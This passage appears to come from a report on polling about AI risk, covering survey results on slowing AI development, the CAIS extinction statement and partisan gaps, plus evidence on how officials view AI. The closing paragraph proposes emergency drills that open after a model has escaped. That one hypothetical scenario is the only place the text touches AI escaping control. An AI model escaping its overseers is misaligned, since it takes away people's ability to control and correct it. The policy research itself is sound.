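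Support for prevention was also high in the Quinnipiac poll. Asked what AI companies should do, 30 per cent chose to stop developing powerful systems until somebody could evaluate their safety, and 47 per cent chose to slow down. CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?* (2026) likewise found that Americans wanted to slow development but not stop it. In the Quinnipiac poll, 86 per cent also supported independent safety standards "even if it slows down AI development". That wording mentions a drawback, but a mild one. A question that mentioned falling behind China or waiting longer for new medicines would probably get less support.

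Pollsters have also used the pandemic comparison in surveys without testing its effect on responses. The Center for AI Safety (CAIS) published a one-sentence statement in 2023 that ranks AI extinction risk with pandemics and nuclear war. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) reports that 70 per cent of 1,001 US voters agreed with it that July, as did about 40 per cent of 273 Harvard undergraduates a year later. In a survey by the research group Rethink Priorities, *Why some people disagree with the CAIS statement on AI*, 59 per cent agreed, and many of those who disagreed thought other problems mattered more. Every respondent in these surveys saw the mention of pandemics. A pollster could cheaply measure its effect by removing it for half the sample.

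One early poll question combined preparation with prevention. In the AI Policy Institute's *Voters Support Bringing EU-Style AI Regulations to the US*, 64 per cent favoured an emergency response capacity that could shut down the riskiest AI research, and 16 per cent opposed it. The same share, 64 per cent, wanted compulsory testing of powerful models. The institute supports regulation and its questions tend to favour it, but the result fits the focus groups, where people also wanted both preparation and prevention.

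Averages may hide growing political differences. In 2023, 42 per cent of liberals and 45 per cent of conservatives worried that AI would end humanity, according to YouGov's *Liberals are increasingly likely to worry about AI ending humanity*. By September 2026 the figures were 61 and 44 per cent. In the British climate experiment, a person's earlier views determined which message worked better, so an AI preparedness message might affect liberals and conservatives in opposite ways and appear to have no effect overall.

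### What is known about officials

Officials, rather than voters, write emergency plans and divide safety budgets, but there is very little evidence about these officials. *Shared (Mis)Understandings and the Governance of AI* (2026) examines the US Senate's hearings on AI oversight in 2023 and 2024. Industry witnesses often described AI's progress as unstoppable. William Dally of the chipmaker Nvidia told senators that "the AI genie is already out of the bottle". Senator Richard Blumenthal concluded that a pause was not feasible, although he knew that many experts had called for one.

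The paper argues that this belief directly affected how senators saw their role and made their job easier, since nobody expects legislators to stop something inevitable. That is plausible, but transcripts can't show whether the witnesses changed Blumenthal's mind or repeated something he already believed. The witnesses were also talking about the technology rather than telling senators to prepare for a disaster.

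Experts may react differently from the public. In one survey on climate technologies, lay people showed signs of worrying less about emissions when they had a technological remedy to rely on, and experts did not. The expert result may not apply to ministers deciding AI policy, because most of them know far less about AI than climate experts know about climate, and they also have elections and budgets to think about.

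Researchers would struggle to recruit enough officials for an experiment. With 300 split into two equal groups, they could reliably detect only a difference of about 16 points or more. Emergency drills are a practical place to start, because officials already attend them. Organisers could randomly assign some teams to a drill that opens with a worrying test result and others to one that opens after the model has escaped, then ask everyone to divide the same safety budget. Officials in the same team would influence each other, so the organisers would need many teams and probably several years of drills.
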